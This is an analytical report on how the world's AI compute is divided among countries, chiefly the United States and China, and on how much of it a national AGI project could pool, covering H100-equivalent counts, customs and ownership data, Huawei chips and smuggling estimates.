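# How much of the world's AI compute a national AGI project would control, compared with rival states

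## What is being divided and how it is counted

A national AGI project is a state-initiated effort to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) by pooling resources, chiefly the chips that train and run AI models. AGI here means AI that matches people across most intellectual work. Comparisons between the United States and China usually count all of each country's chips. A project would have fewer, since private companies own most of the chips and use them to run search engines, advertising and chatbots. The question is therefore how much computing capacity a state's AGI project would have, and how much a rival state's project would have.

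### The units

AI compute is the computing capacity of chips built for training and running AI models. A model learns from data during training, and the finished model performs tasks such as answering questions during inference. Both consist of floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications. FLOP measures the amount of computation, and FLOP per second (FLOP/s) measures its speed.

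Nvidia's H100, the most common AI chip of 2023 and 2024, has a rated speed of 1,979 teraFLOP/s, or about 2 × 10^15 operations per second, in the 8-bit number format that Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) uses as its standard. Chips never sustain their rated speed, and *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025) assumes 40% of it. At that rate, 10,000 H100s would perform about 7 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days, roughly three times the 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP that Berg and Ho give for training GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model.

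The H100-equivalent (H100e) puts different chips on one scale. In *AI Chip Sales*, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI, calculates it by dividing a chip's peak 8-bit speed by the H100's and multiplying by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100 on this measure, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100e. Amazon's Trainium2 counts as about 0.66 H100e, and Huawei's Ascend 910C as a little under 0.8. The Ascend 910C is the leading Chinese chip in the estimates for 2025 in *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025).

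Which chips count as AI chips is a matter of choice. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario, counts any chip at least a quarter as efficient as an Nvidia H100, a threshold set just below Nvidia's A100. Epoch AI's sales data cover the main chips of five designers: Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. These account for most of the world's AI compute, but Huawei is the only Chinese designer included, so the output of smaller Chinese designers is not counted.

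### What the H100e leaves out

How much work a chip can do depends not only on its rated speed but also on how quickly it fetches data from memory and exchanges results with neighbouring chips, and on how well software keeps it busy. Google Cloud's *AI accelerator performance and benchmarking* warns that low memory bandwidth can hold back a chip with a high FLOP rating, and that a model built for one chip may run badly on another. A government that pooled a million H100e from three designers would therefore have less usable capacity, at least at first, than one with a million H100e of a single type.

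The size of the distortion became clearer in November 2026, when Epoch AI published an index of inference capacity. In *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, Li (2026) bases the index on memory and communication between chips as well as FLOP/s. The index assumes a model working through a long task on its own, with 262,000 tokens (fragments of words) already in memory and about 1,000 new ones in each request, according to a Russian-language news report, *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026). Nvidia's GB300 has eight times the capacity of the older H200 on that workload, but only about 2.5 times when capacity is counted in H100e.

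Worldwide 8-bit capacity grew 2.6 times between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, while inference capacity, as measured by the index, grew 4.6 times (90% range 4.2 to 5.1). Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the GB300, made up half of the 8-bit capacity and 73% of the inference capacity. A country with more than its share of Blackwell chips is therefore further ahead in inference than its H100e count suggests. The index ignores software, however, and in one check with the model Kimi K3, a GB300 delivered about half the modelled throughput. Nearly all published estimates use the H100e, which is a fair guide to training but a poorer guide to how many AI systems a project could run at once.

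### Stock, additions and chips that are switched on

All counts of the chips are indirect estimates. For Nvidia and AMD, You and colleagues at Epoch AI start from reported revenue, divide it among products, and then divide by an estimated price per chip. They use less direct methods for Google's and Amazon's chips and rely on outside analysts for Huawei's. In most of their 90% intervals, the upper end is about twice the lower end. The Nvidia estimates can be checked against a statement by the company's chief executive, who said it had shipped 4 million Hopper chips (the H100's generation) and 3 million Blackwell chips outside China by October 2025. The model's estimates were close, at 4.3 million and 2.54 million. A revision in January 2026 raised the estimated computing capacity of Google's chips by 36% but their number by only about 5%, because the researchers now assumed a faster switch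 to newer models.

The running total of these sales gives the installed stock, meaning the AI compute in use or awaiting use. Epoch AI does not subtract retired chips, reasoning that old chips are few compared with new ones. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* reports that the compute sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. If that pace holds, 60% of the stock at any moment is less than a year old. A country's share of the past year's sales can therefore differ a good deal from its share of the stock, and the effect of a new trade rule appears in sales first.

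Operational compute is the part of the stock already running in data centres. Epoch AI's newsletter post *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* estimates that 20 million H100e had been sold by the end of 2025 and that 16 million, or 80%, were operational, assuming a chip takes one quarter to go from sale to service. The 80% follows from the growth rate, because a stock that multiplies by 2.5 a year was about 80% of its present size three months ago. Epoch AI's model of OpenAI's fleet allows a lag of half a quarter to two quarters, which at the same growth rate gives an operational fraction between 89% and 63%. A shortage of electricity or finished buildings would push a country's fraction towards 63% or below it.

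### Four ways to have a chip

Even with a perfect count, "China's compute" or "America's compute" can mean several things. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) separates how much compute exists from who owns it and who uses it. Epoch AI also has a dataset built on customs records, which show where chips end up. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that 72% of the compute sold since 2022 is located in the United States and about 10% in China. For a national project, whether a state can direct the chips' work matters more than who owns them, who uses them or where they are.

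Suppose an American company owns a chip in a data centre in Malaysia and rents it to a Chinese firm, which trains a model on it.

| Sense | What it asks | Where the chip counts |
|---|---|---|
| Location | In which country does the chip stand? | Malaysia |
| Ownership | Whose company owns it? | United States |
| Use | Whose company runs its work on it? | China |
| Control by a state | Which government can decide what it computes? | Depends on law, contract and force |

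The last row has no simple entry because three governments have some control over the chip. Beijing may be able to tell the Chinese firm what to run while the lease lasts. Washington may be able to make the owner end the lease, and Malaysia could cut the power or seize the building. A government that can only stop the chip can shrink a rival's project but not add compute to its own. To add the chip to an American project, Washington would need the owner to hand over the capacity and Malaysia to let it keep running.

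Such cases can change a comparison substantially. Suppose American firms own 1.1 million H100e and rent 100,000 of them to Chinese firms, which own another 200,000. The American lead is 5.5 to 1 by ownership but 3.3 to 1 by use, since American firms use 1 million H100e and Chinese firms use 300,000. Dean made a similar adjustment for the end of 2024. He assumed that China used about half of the compute owned outside the United States and China, much of it in Malaysia and Singapore, which gave China a 14% share by use, compared with 9% for the four big Chinese owners.

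Within a single country, too, the company that uses compute may not control it. Cloud companies own virtually all the compute used by OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading American developers. Some of it runs the developers' models in products that the cloud companies sell, and Epoch AI notes that a developer may be unable to move that capacity to research. Counting this capacity or leaving it out changes the two developers' totals by perhaps 10 to 25%.

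### From a country's compute to a project's

Four factors lead from the world's chips to a project's:

**project compute = world stock × national share × operational fraction × consolidation fraction**

The consolidation fraction is the part of a country's AI compute that its national project controls. Here the fraction applies to operational compute, because the third factor has already removed idle chips. The equation is true by definition, so it predicts nothing, but it can show which quantity a disagreement is about if "national share" is defined the same way throughout. If national share is measured by location, a project's offshore compute (capacity its firms use in other countries) has to be added separately.

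Write W for the world stock, s for the national share, o for the operational fraction and c for the consolidation fraction. The compute ratio, one project's compute divided by its rival's, is then:

(W × s₁ × o₁ × c₁) / (W × s₂ × o₂ × c₂) = (s₁ / s₂) × (o₁ / o₂) × (c₁ / c₂)

The world stock cancels out of the ratio between two countries' projects, so people can agree on the ratio even if one thinks the world has 20 million H100e and another thinks it has 40 million. If both countries bring chips into service equally fast, the operational fractions cancel too, and the ratio equals the ratio of national shares times the ratio of consolidation fractions. A country with 60% of the world's compute that pools a fifth of it then has as large a project as a country with 15% that pools four-fifths.

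Only errors that affect both countries alike cancel out in this way. A mistake about Google's chips mostly affects the American total, and one about Huawei's chips mostly affects the Chinese total, so either would distort the ratio. The ratio is also distorted if the two countries own different kinds of chip, because the H100e doesn't account for memory and networking. The world stock still matters for absolute questions, such as whether either project could carry out a training run of a given size.

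### What would count as a national project

Berg and Ho give the loose phrase "Manhattan Project for AI" three defining features: the US government starts the project, the project combines private AI resources, including compute, and total investment in compute reaches about the same fraction of US GDP as the Manhattan Project or the Apollo programme did at its peak. They put those peaks at 0.4% and 0.8% of GDP, or about $122 billion and $244 billion a year in the 2025 economy, and estimate that a project on this scale could assemble around 27 million H100e by the end of 2027. They do not predict that it will happen, and they leave open how secret it would be and how much it would rely on private companies. The definition also works for China if the Chinese government is substituted for the US government.

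The second feature, consolidation, raises the fraction of existing chips that the project controls, and could in principle happen quickly. The third, spending, adds new chips, which takes longer. It raises the national share only if those chips would otherwise have gone abroad or never been made. A project could have either feature without the other.

Berg and Ho report that in November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, listed first among its recommendations that Congress set up and fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to win the race to AGI. In the months that followed, the Department of Energy repeatedly compared AI to the Manhattan Project and offered its help.

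On 4 October 2026 President Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force", the newest federal body in this field, under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The name is little guide to the force's aims, because an executive order of 29 September had required agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence", according to STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026). The force coordinates federal policy and has 120 days, until about 1 February 2027, to report on AI's risks and opportunities and on the government's role. Its other leaders come from the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon and the federal personnel office, and it answers to Trump and his chief of staff, according to Republic World's *After White House Meet With AI CEOs, Trump Taps Jay Clayton*.

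Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* reports that the force will not work as a research laboratory, and the accounts of its launch mention no chips, no budget for buying any and no power over companies' data centres. It has at most the first of Berg and Ho's three features. Its report is due in December 2026. For now, the force controls no known compute, and the consolidation fraction of a US project is zero unless one counts the supercomputers that federal agencies already own.

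## How the world's AI compute is split among countries

Researchers estimate each country's share of the world's AI compute in four ways: counting the chips that designers sell, following shipments through customs, working out which companies own the chips, and listing the data centres known to hold them. Most estimates put the United States' share at about 70 to 75%. Estimates of China's share range from 5 to 15%, so estimates of the US lead vary widely. With 72% of the world's compute, the United States would have about 14 times as much as China if China has 5%, and about 5 times as much if China has 15%.

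### Chip sales

Epoch AI counts 20 million H100e sold worldwide by the end of 2025, but lower totals are still in circulation. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reported more than 15 million in January 2026, and Stanford HAI's annual survey, the *AI Index Report 2026*, gives 17.1 million. These totals probably come from one database read at different times. The Decoder took its figure from Epoch AI, and Stanford's growth rate of 3.3 times a year since 2022 matches the one Emberson reports for Epoch AI in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. The choice of total still affects national shares. Two million Chinese H100e are 13% of 15 million but 10% of 20 million.

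If the world's stock of AI compute has grown by a factor of 2.5 a year since the end of 2025, as sales recently have, it reached about 32 million H100e in mid-2026 and will be near 50 million at the end of the year. These are extrapolations, but shipments of Google's TPU chips, at least, show no slowdown. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom, which supplies them, shipped about 800,000 in the third quarter of 2026. Those chips amount to 2 million H100e, double the previous quarter's output and a tenth of all the AI compute sold by the end of 2025.

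It is hard to tell from total chip sales how compute is split among countries, and the totals have bigger gaps for some countries than for others. Epoch AI's counts begin in 2022 for Nvidia, in 2023 for Google and in 2024 for Amazon, AMD and Huawei. They leave out Huawei's earlier chips and all chips from smaller Chinese designers, which lowers China's share. The missing Huawei years can't matter much, because at recent growth rates chips sold before 2024 make up at most about a sixth of the end-2025 stock. Epoch AI is least confident in its figures for an American chip, Amazon's Trainium.

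### Customs records

Lucio Melito and Isabel Juniewicz of Epoch AI tracked where AI chips end up by combining customs records from around the world with data on domestic production. Their AI Chip Imports explorer, released on 27 October 2026, gives a split since 2022 of 72% for the United States and about 10% for China. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* says the Chinese figure includes the chips that China makes itself.

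The method works because almost all advanced AI chips pass through Taiwan for packaging, the step that joins the finished silicon to its memory (何, 2026, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, a Taiwanese news report). A chip bound for a data centre in Texas is therefore recorded in export and import declarations. Chips that China makes and keeps cross no border, so the researchers need production data for those.

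The 72% is an average over four and a half years, during which the American share rose. Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter that summarises the explorer, puts the American share of new compute at 60 to 63% in each year from 2022 to 2024, about 72% in 2025 and 78% in the first half of 2026. Chips sold in 2025 made up about 60% of the stock at the end of that year, so the American share of the stock was then roughly 0.6 × 72% + 0.4 × 62%, or 68%. If the stock reaches 50 million H100e at the end of 2026 and the United States keeps taking 78% of new chips, its share of the stock will be about 74%.

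China received about 18% of AI chips by number but 10% of the computing capacity, so the average chip in China has about half the rated speed of the average chip elsewhere. 何 attributes the gap to China's reliance on slower chips and to American export controls, which limit sales of advanced chips to China.

Customs categories are broader than a single chip model, so converting a declared shipment into H100e requires assumptions about which chips it contained. Traders can also misdeclare or hide shipments. Juniewicz compared Chinese and Malaysian customs records in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports, so a researcher using only Malaysian records would have missed most of the trade. Smuggled chips don't always disappear from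 trade data, because the smuggler is evading American law and an importer in China may have little reason to hide a server from Chinese customs. Chips smuggled by other routes may not appear in either country's records.

Even perfect customs records would give only a chip's location, not its owner or user.

### Owners

*Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (Epoch AI, 2026), which counts chips by owner, gives the lowest figure for China: just over 5% of the world's computing capacity at the end of 2025. This covers all Nvidia, AMD and Huawei chips bought by customers in mainland China. Epoch AI started from the sales totals and divided the chips among buyers using analysts' estimates, financial disclosures, capital spending and its own studies of large data centres. China's share was smaller than that of any one of the top American hyperscalers (the largest data-centre companies), and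 it had been falling.

The five American hyperscalers alone held 71% of the world's AI compute, so American companies together held well over 70%. Their share was a little more than the 68% located in the United States at the same date. The two figures come from different methods, so the gap could be an error, but American companies also own data centres abroad, so their share would be expected to be larger.

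The count by owner leaves out two large sources of Chinese compute. The first is smuggled chips, which remain in the world total under whichever company outside China first bought them. The second is compute that Chinese companies rent abroad, which counts for another country because Epoch AI's *Data on AI Chip Owners* covers ownership, not use. OpenAI also rents its compute, but mostly from American companies, so it still counts as American.

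### Known clusters

The most quoted split, about 75% for the United States and 15% for China, is also the oldest. It comes from *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which gathered evidence on individual AI supercomputers, or clusters (large groups of chips wired together to work on one task), and added up their 16-bit performance. The percentages are shares of the total in its dataset, which covers only part of the world's clusters.

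The cluster dataset, published in April 2025, is a partial list that seems to cover some countries better than others, which would distort their shares. It gave the United States 75% of the world's AI compute. Customs records show that the United States received 60 to 63% of new compute each year from 2022 to 2024, so its share of the stock at the start of 2025 was close to that. The dataset also left only 10% for all countries other than the United States and China, while the customs records leave 18% even now that the American share has risen. A likely reason is that American companies announce their largest clusters and many smaller installations in other countries attract no attention.

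China's real share could be below 15%, even though Chinese operators disclose little. A Federal Reserve (2026) note that uses Epoch AI's cluster data up to July 2025 warns that the Chinese figures cover only verified systems and are lower bounds. That warning applies to the amount of compute in China, but China's share also depends on how much compute other countries have, and the dataset missed clusters there too. The customs estimate, which does not depend on anyone spotting a cluster, puts China's share below 15%.

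Lists of clusters are still the best evidence about individual sites, for instance whether a country has one large enough for a given training run. Counts of data centres are less useful. Stanford HAI reports 5,427 in the United States, but a data centre can hold a few hundred AI chips, several hundred thousand, or none.

### How the 75/15 split became a current figure

In early 2026, MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026), a bulletin from the American arm of a Japanese bank, stated that the United States "currently controls about 75% of global frontier AI compute", compared with 15% for China, under 5% for the European Union and 5% for others. It labels the data "2025-26 estimates" and credits Epoch AI and the Federal Reserve.

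The first two numbers match the cluster dataset exactly, and the last two add up to the 10% that the dataset left for everyone else, so all four almost certainly came from it. But the bulletin presents a share of the clusters in one dataset as a share of all frontier compute, and a result published in April 2025 as current. It also uses the word "controls", which the study did not. The study added up the performance of machines, and a machine's presence in a country doesn't establish who directs it.

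IFP, a Washington think tank, similarly writes that roughly 75% of the world's AI compute is deployed in the United States. 何 reports that Epoch AI had earlier put the American share at about 75% at the end of 2025, while the customs data imply 68% for that date. Either claim may rest on another calculation, but 75% is the figure in the cluster dataset. By November 2026 some writers had switched to the newer series. Understanding AI's *19 charts that explain the state of AI* (2026), for example, gives the share of compute located in the United States as more than 70% and growing.

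The old figure of 75% for the United States causes little error, because the real share has risen towards it and may be about 74% by the end of 2026. The accompanying figure of 15% for China is too high, so using both gives an American lead of 5 to 1, whereas the customs data give 7 to 1.

### Why China's share comes out at 5, 10 or 15%

Most of the disagreement disappears once the same chips are in each count. Chinese companies' 5% of 20 million H100e is 1 million. To this one can add smuggled chips, which Epoch AI estimated in April 2026 from court cases, press reports and other evidence. Its median is 660,000 H100e through 2025, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million:

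1,000,000 + 660,000 = 1,660,000 H100e

1,660,000 / 20,000,000 = 8.3%

Because the ownership figure is given only as "just over" 5%, adding the smuggled chips puts China's share between 8 and 9%. The world total stays at 20 million because it already included those chips under other owners. China's share would be about 6.5% at the low end of the smuggling range and 13% at the high end, so the uncertainty from smuggling alone is larger than the difference between the ownership and customs figures.

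Ten per cent of 20 million would be 2 million H100e, which leaves about 340,000 unexplained. Rounding could explain part of this gap. Chips from the smaller Chinese designers, which the sales data omit, and chips in China that belong to foreign companies could explain more of it. The periods also differ, since the customs series runs to June 2026 and the ownership figure stops at the end of 2025.

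Epoch AI also describes its median estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100e as roughly a third of China's compute, which supports a total of about 2 million, or 10% of the world's. This confirmation is weaker than it looks, because Juniewicz wrote the smuggling study and is also one of the two researchers behind the customs explorer.

ChinaTalk's newsletter article *How Much Compute Does China Have?* provides an outside check, estimating that China can use about 2.8 million H100e. That total includes chips that China bought legally, smuggled in, made at home or can reach remotely in other countries. For a companion article, Nick Corvino instead estimated how much compute China would need to train and run its models, and also reached about 2.8 million. The two calculations were done independently, but both are very uncertain, so some of the agreement may be luck. ChinaTalk says it is confident only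 to within an order of magnitude.

The estimate of 2.8 million H100e is 14% of the end-2025 stock. It is higher than the customs figure mainly because it includes compute that Chinese firms rent abroad. The 14% is very close to the cluster dataset's 15% only by coincidence, since the 15% is a share of a partial list of machines in early 2025, while the 14% covers all the compute Chinese users could access about a year later.

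The right figure depends on the question:

- The 5% measures what Chinese companies have bought openly, so it is the one to use in judging how far export controls have limited legal purchases.
- The 10% measures what stands in China. It is the best starting point for a national project, since Beijing can send officials into a data centre in Inner Mongolia whoever owns the chips and however they arrived.
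- The 14% measures what Chinese developers can use at present. A project could not rely on all of it, because a foreign owner or government could cut off the rented part.
- The 15% describes the known clusters of early 2025 and is now of historical interest.

Whether a Chinese project could match an American one can depend on China's share of the world's compute. Suppose a US project pooled a tenth of the compute located in the United States, which is about 7% of the world's. If China has 15% of the world's compute, its project could match the US one by pooling about half of the country's compute. If China has 10%, it would need to pool 72%. If China has 5%, it would fall short even if it pooled all of the country's compute.

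### Europe, India and other countries

The United States has 72% of the world's AI compute and China has 10%, which leaves about 18% for all other countries. Their position has weakened recently, as they and China together received only 22% of the compute added in the first half of 2026.

There is little data on individual countries in this group. ABP Live, an Indian news outlet, puts India's share of the world's compute at 1.6% in a Hindi-language explainer from October 2026. The explainer compares this with Epoch AI's 72% for the United States, so the Indian figure probably also refers to where the compute is located. The only number for the European Union is MUFG's "under 5%", which shares the weaknesses of the cluster dataset it is based on. In *Where is Europe's AI boom?*, a newspaper column from November 2026, Keynes also describes the EU's share of the world's chips as tiny and notes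 that only one of the top 64 large language models is European.

The data give only an upper limit for the Gulf states and Russia. Their shares are part of the 18% that also covers the EU, India, Britain, Japan, South Korea and the data-centre hubs of South-East Asia. If the EU has nearly 5% and India 1.6%, about 11 or 12% is left for all the others. Russia or the Gulf states could equal China only by holding nearly all of that, which is very unlikely. A third national project on the scale of a Chinese one would therefore need compute from several countries, or from American companies.

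| Country or region | Share | Sense of "share" | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 72% | Location, all compute supplied since 2022 | 2022 to June 2026 | Epoch AI |
| United States | 78% | Location, new compute only | January to June 2026 | Banyan Hill |
| United States | about 68% | Location, stock | End of 2025 | Calculated from yearly shares |
| United States | over 70% | Ownership, five hyperscalers alone | End of 2025 | Epoch AI |
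| United States | 75% | Known clusters only | Early 2025 | *Trends in AI Supercomputers* |
| China | about 10% | Location, Chinese-made chips included | 2022 to June 2026 | Epoch AI |
| China | just over 5% | Ownership, without smuggled or rented chips | End of 2025 | Epoch AI |
| China | 8 to 9% | Ownership plus median smuggling | End of 2025 | Calculated from Epoch AI's estimates |
| China | about 14% | Use, with compute rented abroad | Set against end-2025 stock | Calculated from ChinaTalk's total |
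| China | 15% | Known clusters only | Early 2025 | *Trends in AI Supercomputers* |
| European Union | under 5% | Probably known clusters only | Labelled 2025–26, probably early 2025 | MUFG |
| India | 1.6% | Probably location | Published October 2026 | ABP Live |
| All except the US and China (including the EU, India, the Gulf states and Russia) | about 18% | Location, by subtraction | 2022 to June 2026 | Calculated from Epoch AI's shares |

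## Where China's compute comes from

China buys AI chips legally from American companies, makes its own, smuggles others in and rents more in other countries. Aqib Zakaria made the most complete count of all four sources for ChinaTalk in spring 2026. He found about 460,000 H100e of legal imports, 904,000 from Chinese designers, 452,000 smuggled and just over 1 million rented abroad. The evidence gets weaker in roughly that order. Nvidia and AMD publish accounts, while smugglers hide their sales and cloud companies do not disclose how much of their capacity Chinese customers use.

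### Legal imports

Until October 2022, Chinese companies could buy Nvidia's best chips, and Zakaria estimates that they bought about 198,000 A100s, the model before the H100. The United States then limited exports based on a chip's speed and how fast it exchanges data with other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which were about as fast as the A100 and H100 but exchanged data more slowly. It sold nearly 240,000 of them in China before a stricter rule ended those sales in October 2023. Its next chip for China, the H20, had about 15% of the speed of the H200, Nvidia's best chip at the time. Chinese customers bought about 1.5 million H20s before the United States restricted the chip in April 2025. The United States lifted the restriction that July, but China then limited imports.

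The H20 makes up three-quarters of the AI chips that China imported legally but only about half of their total computing power of 460,000 H100e. It has high memory bandwidth, and Zakaria thinks it is arguably better than an H100 at running finished models, so the H100e total understates how useful China's legal imports are for inference. His range for that total is 395,000 to 570,000 H100e. Most of the uncertainty comes from the A100, which Nvidia sold worldwide without a separate model for China.

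The H200 could add more than all these purchases together. Its rated speed is about the same as an H100's. President Trump announced in December 2025 that Chinese companies could buy it, and the resulting rule caps exports at half of what American customers receive. IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimates that this could allow between 787,000 and 1 million chips. Chinese companies had ordered more than 2 million by January 2026. Nvidia had 700,000 in stock and made about 250,000 more, then stopped production in early March because Beijing had not approved the imports. Later that month, Nvidia's chief executive said approvals had come and production would restart.

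However, H200s that have been ordered, licensed or built may not have been delivered to China. IFP's inventory figure for late March assumes that Nvidia had sold none of its 950,000 H200s, and ChinaTalk leaves the orders out of its count because they were unconfirmed. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King, May 2026) says that licences were reportedly capped at 75,000 chips per customer, so 14 customers would have to buy the maximum to reach a million. China could therefore have anywhere from almost no H200s to about a million in late 2026.

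### Chips from Chinese designers

Huawei supplies most of China's domestically made compute. ChinaTalk counts about 600,000 of its Ascend 910B chips and 650,000 of the faster 910C, together about 700,000 H100e. SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, similarly counts 507,000 Ascends in 2024 and 805,000 in 2025, including 653,000 of the 910C. The two counts are not independent, because ChinaTalk took its figures from Epoch AI, which relies on outside analysts for its Huawei data. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) reports that Huawei had sold 907,000 of the 910C by the end of March 2026. That brings Huawei's total to about 890,000 H100e.

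Nearly all of this compute can be assigned to China. In September 2026 Huawei shelved its plan to sell AI chips worldwide because it could not meet demand at home (Shilov, 2026, *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*).

Nine smaller designers add about 204,000 H100e. The largest, Alibaba's chip subsidiary T-Head, has sold about 470,000 chips, but they are slow and amount to only 70,500 H100e. Epoch AI's sales data omit these nine designers. Including them closes about 60% of the gap between the customs count of China's compute and the count by owner, including smuggled chips. ChinaTalk's range for all Chinese designers is 560,000 to 1.1 million H100e. The main uncertainty is how to convert Huawei's chips into H100e.

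Many of these "domestic" chips contain foreign parts. A teardown of the 910C found logic dies (the pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic) from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) from the South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix. The United States has restricted sales to Huawei since 2019, so the company probably obtained many of these parts through intermediaries. Epoch AI reports that Huawei stockpiled and smuggled large amounts of both kinds in 2024 and 2025. Before American controls on HBM took effect in December 2024, Chinese firms also built up more than 10 million foreign stacks, enough for 1 to 2 million Ascends.

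These parts do not need a separate entry in the count, since a 910C with a Taiwanese die is already among Huawei's sales. They do mean that Huawei's past output is a poor guide to what China can make alone. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce 1.5 million Ascends in 2026, or 880,000 H100e, in this mix:

- 750,000 of the new 950PR, with slower memory that Chinese suppliers can provide.
- 430,000 of the 910C, with HBM from the foreign stockpile or smuggled in 2025.
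- 240,000 of the 950DT, with Chinese HBM.
- 80,000 of the 950DT, with smuggled HBM.

IFP's figure for Chinese production in 2026 is much lower. IFP says a million H200s would be about four times what China could make that year, which implies about 250,000 H100e. Estimates of Chinese production therefore differ widely, though IFP may be leaving out chips that depend on foreign or slower memory.

### Why rated speed may overstate Ascend capacity

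Large training runs need tens of thousands of chips working together, and chips sit idle while they wait for data from the others. How often this happens depends on the network and the software, and the H100e doesn't account for either. CANN, Huawei's software for programming its chips, is much less mature than Nvidia's equivalent, CUDA. When the Chinese developer DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascends, it could not complete a training run even with help from Huawei's engineers, and it went back to Nvidia chips. In a separate article, Epoch AI describes the software for Chinese chips in general as bug-prone, poorly documented and unstable.

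Huawei tries to make up for weaker chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix system links 384 chips, compared with 72 in a rack of Nvidia's Blackwells, though each Huawei chip's link is less than half as fast. A system of 8,192 chips is due in the last quarter of 2026. Data travelling between distant chips will share links with other traffic, so the system's speed will depend on how well the software keeps heavy traffic between nearby chips. Huawei has not published the network measurements needed to judge how well this works.

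Nobody has a reliable figure for the overall loss. If, for example, H100s sustain 40% of their rated speed in training and Ascends sustain 25%, Huawei's 890,000 H100e can do the training work of about 560,000 H100s.

Some evidence also favours Huawei. Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, claims to have trained a model with a trillion parameters (the numbers a model learns) on 50,000 domestic chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* leaves open whether the claim is plausible. The H100e may also understate how well some Ascend chips perform at inference. Generating text requires reading the model from memory repeatedly, and the 950DT has about half the computing speed of an H100 but similar memory bandwidth. The 950PR, which makes up half of Huawei's expected output in 2026, has less than half the 950DT's bandwidth, so it would not have this advantage.

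### Horinger

Huawei's campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is probably one of the three largest AI data centres in China. Huawei doesn't disclose how many chips it holds, so Cottier and Bye estimated the number from satellite images. They measured the cooling units on the buildings and calculated how much heat these could remove, which limits how much power the chips can use. They left out one zone because it had too few cooling towers for AI chips. The four remaining buildings had a capacity of 286 megawatts.

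To decide which buildings were running, the researchers looked for water vapour above the cooling towers and for the coloured "ghosts" that appear around fans moving while the satellite takes its picture. Three buildings showed such signs. Epoch AI's page on the site, *Huawei Horinger*, assumes that about 76% of the racks are in use, the rate reported for data centres in the area, and puts the power in use at 170 megawatts. Assuming that the racks contained the chips Huawei was selling four months before each building opened, the researchers estimated that the site had about 105,000 of the 910C and 8,000 of the 910B, or 81,000 H100e, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000.

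Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*, a Spanish news report, says the site has a 304-megawatt substation and 230 megawatts of backup generators. Both figures are close to the estimated 286 megawatts, so the power estimate is probably about right. Neither figure shows which chips are inside or how many, and that uncertainty accounts for much of the wide range.

The world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, has about 14 times as much compute as Horinger, which implies about 1.1 million H100e. That is more than the combined compute of all the Ascend 910B and 910C chips that Huawei had sold by March 2026. Horinger's fourth building should open around 22 December 2026 and raise the site's total to 104,000 H100e. Only two other Chinese sites, VNET's at Bayin Ulanqab and Huawei's at Wuhu, seem likely to match it. To use even 300,000 H100e for one training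 run, a Chinese project would therefore have to link several sites or build a new one.

Horinger is limited more by chips than by electricity. Nvidia's latest chips do about 2.5 times as much computation per unit of power as Huawei's Ascend chips, so a Chinese data centre using Ascends would have about 40% of the compute of an American one that used the same amount of electricity.

### Smuggled chips

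Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100e into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. China had acquired about 1.2 million more H100e through legal imports and its own production. Smuggled chips would therefore make up about a third of the total at the median estimate (660,000 out of 1.86 million), about a fifth at the low end of the range, and more than half at the high end.

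A smuggled chip has to leave the legal supply chain and then find a buyer in China. The study estimates the same quantity from each side. For diversion, which is the exit from the legal chain, it lists the cases in American indictments and press investigations from 2024 and 2025. These come to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e. Two cases account for almost 90% of the computing capacity:

- **Supermicro.** American prosecutors accuse employees of this server maker of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips, or about 141,000 H100e. The indictment explicitly says only that $510 million of servers reached China, though other passages suggest at least half did. The model assumes between $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion.
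- **Megaspeed.** This Singaporean cloud company imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia found only about 86,000 at its sites. The study lists the missing 50,000 as about 111,000 H100e, and the model allows for the possibility that none of them went to China.

The researchers then assumed that about 80% of what the cases allege is accurate, which lowers the estimate, and that investigators and journalists have found only about a quarter of all diversion, which raises it much more. Nobody knows the true detection rate. The researchers based theirs partly on studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud, and used a range of 10 to 80% in the main text, though a note gives 10 to 60%. If investigators had found 200,000 smuggled H100e, the true total would be 2 million at a detection rate of 10% and 250,000 at 80%. Overall, the diversion side of the model gives a median of 530,000 H100e,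 with a range from 180,000 to 1.6 million.

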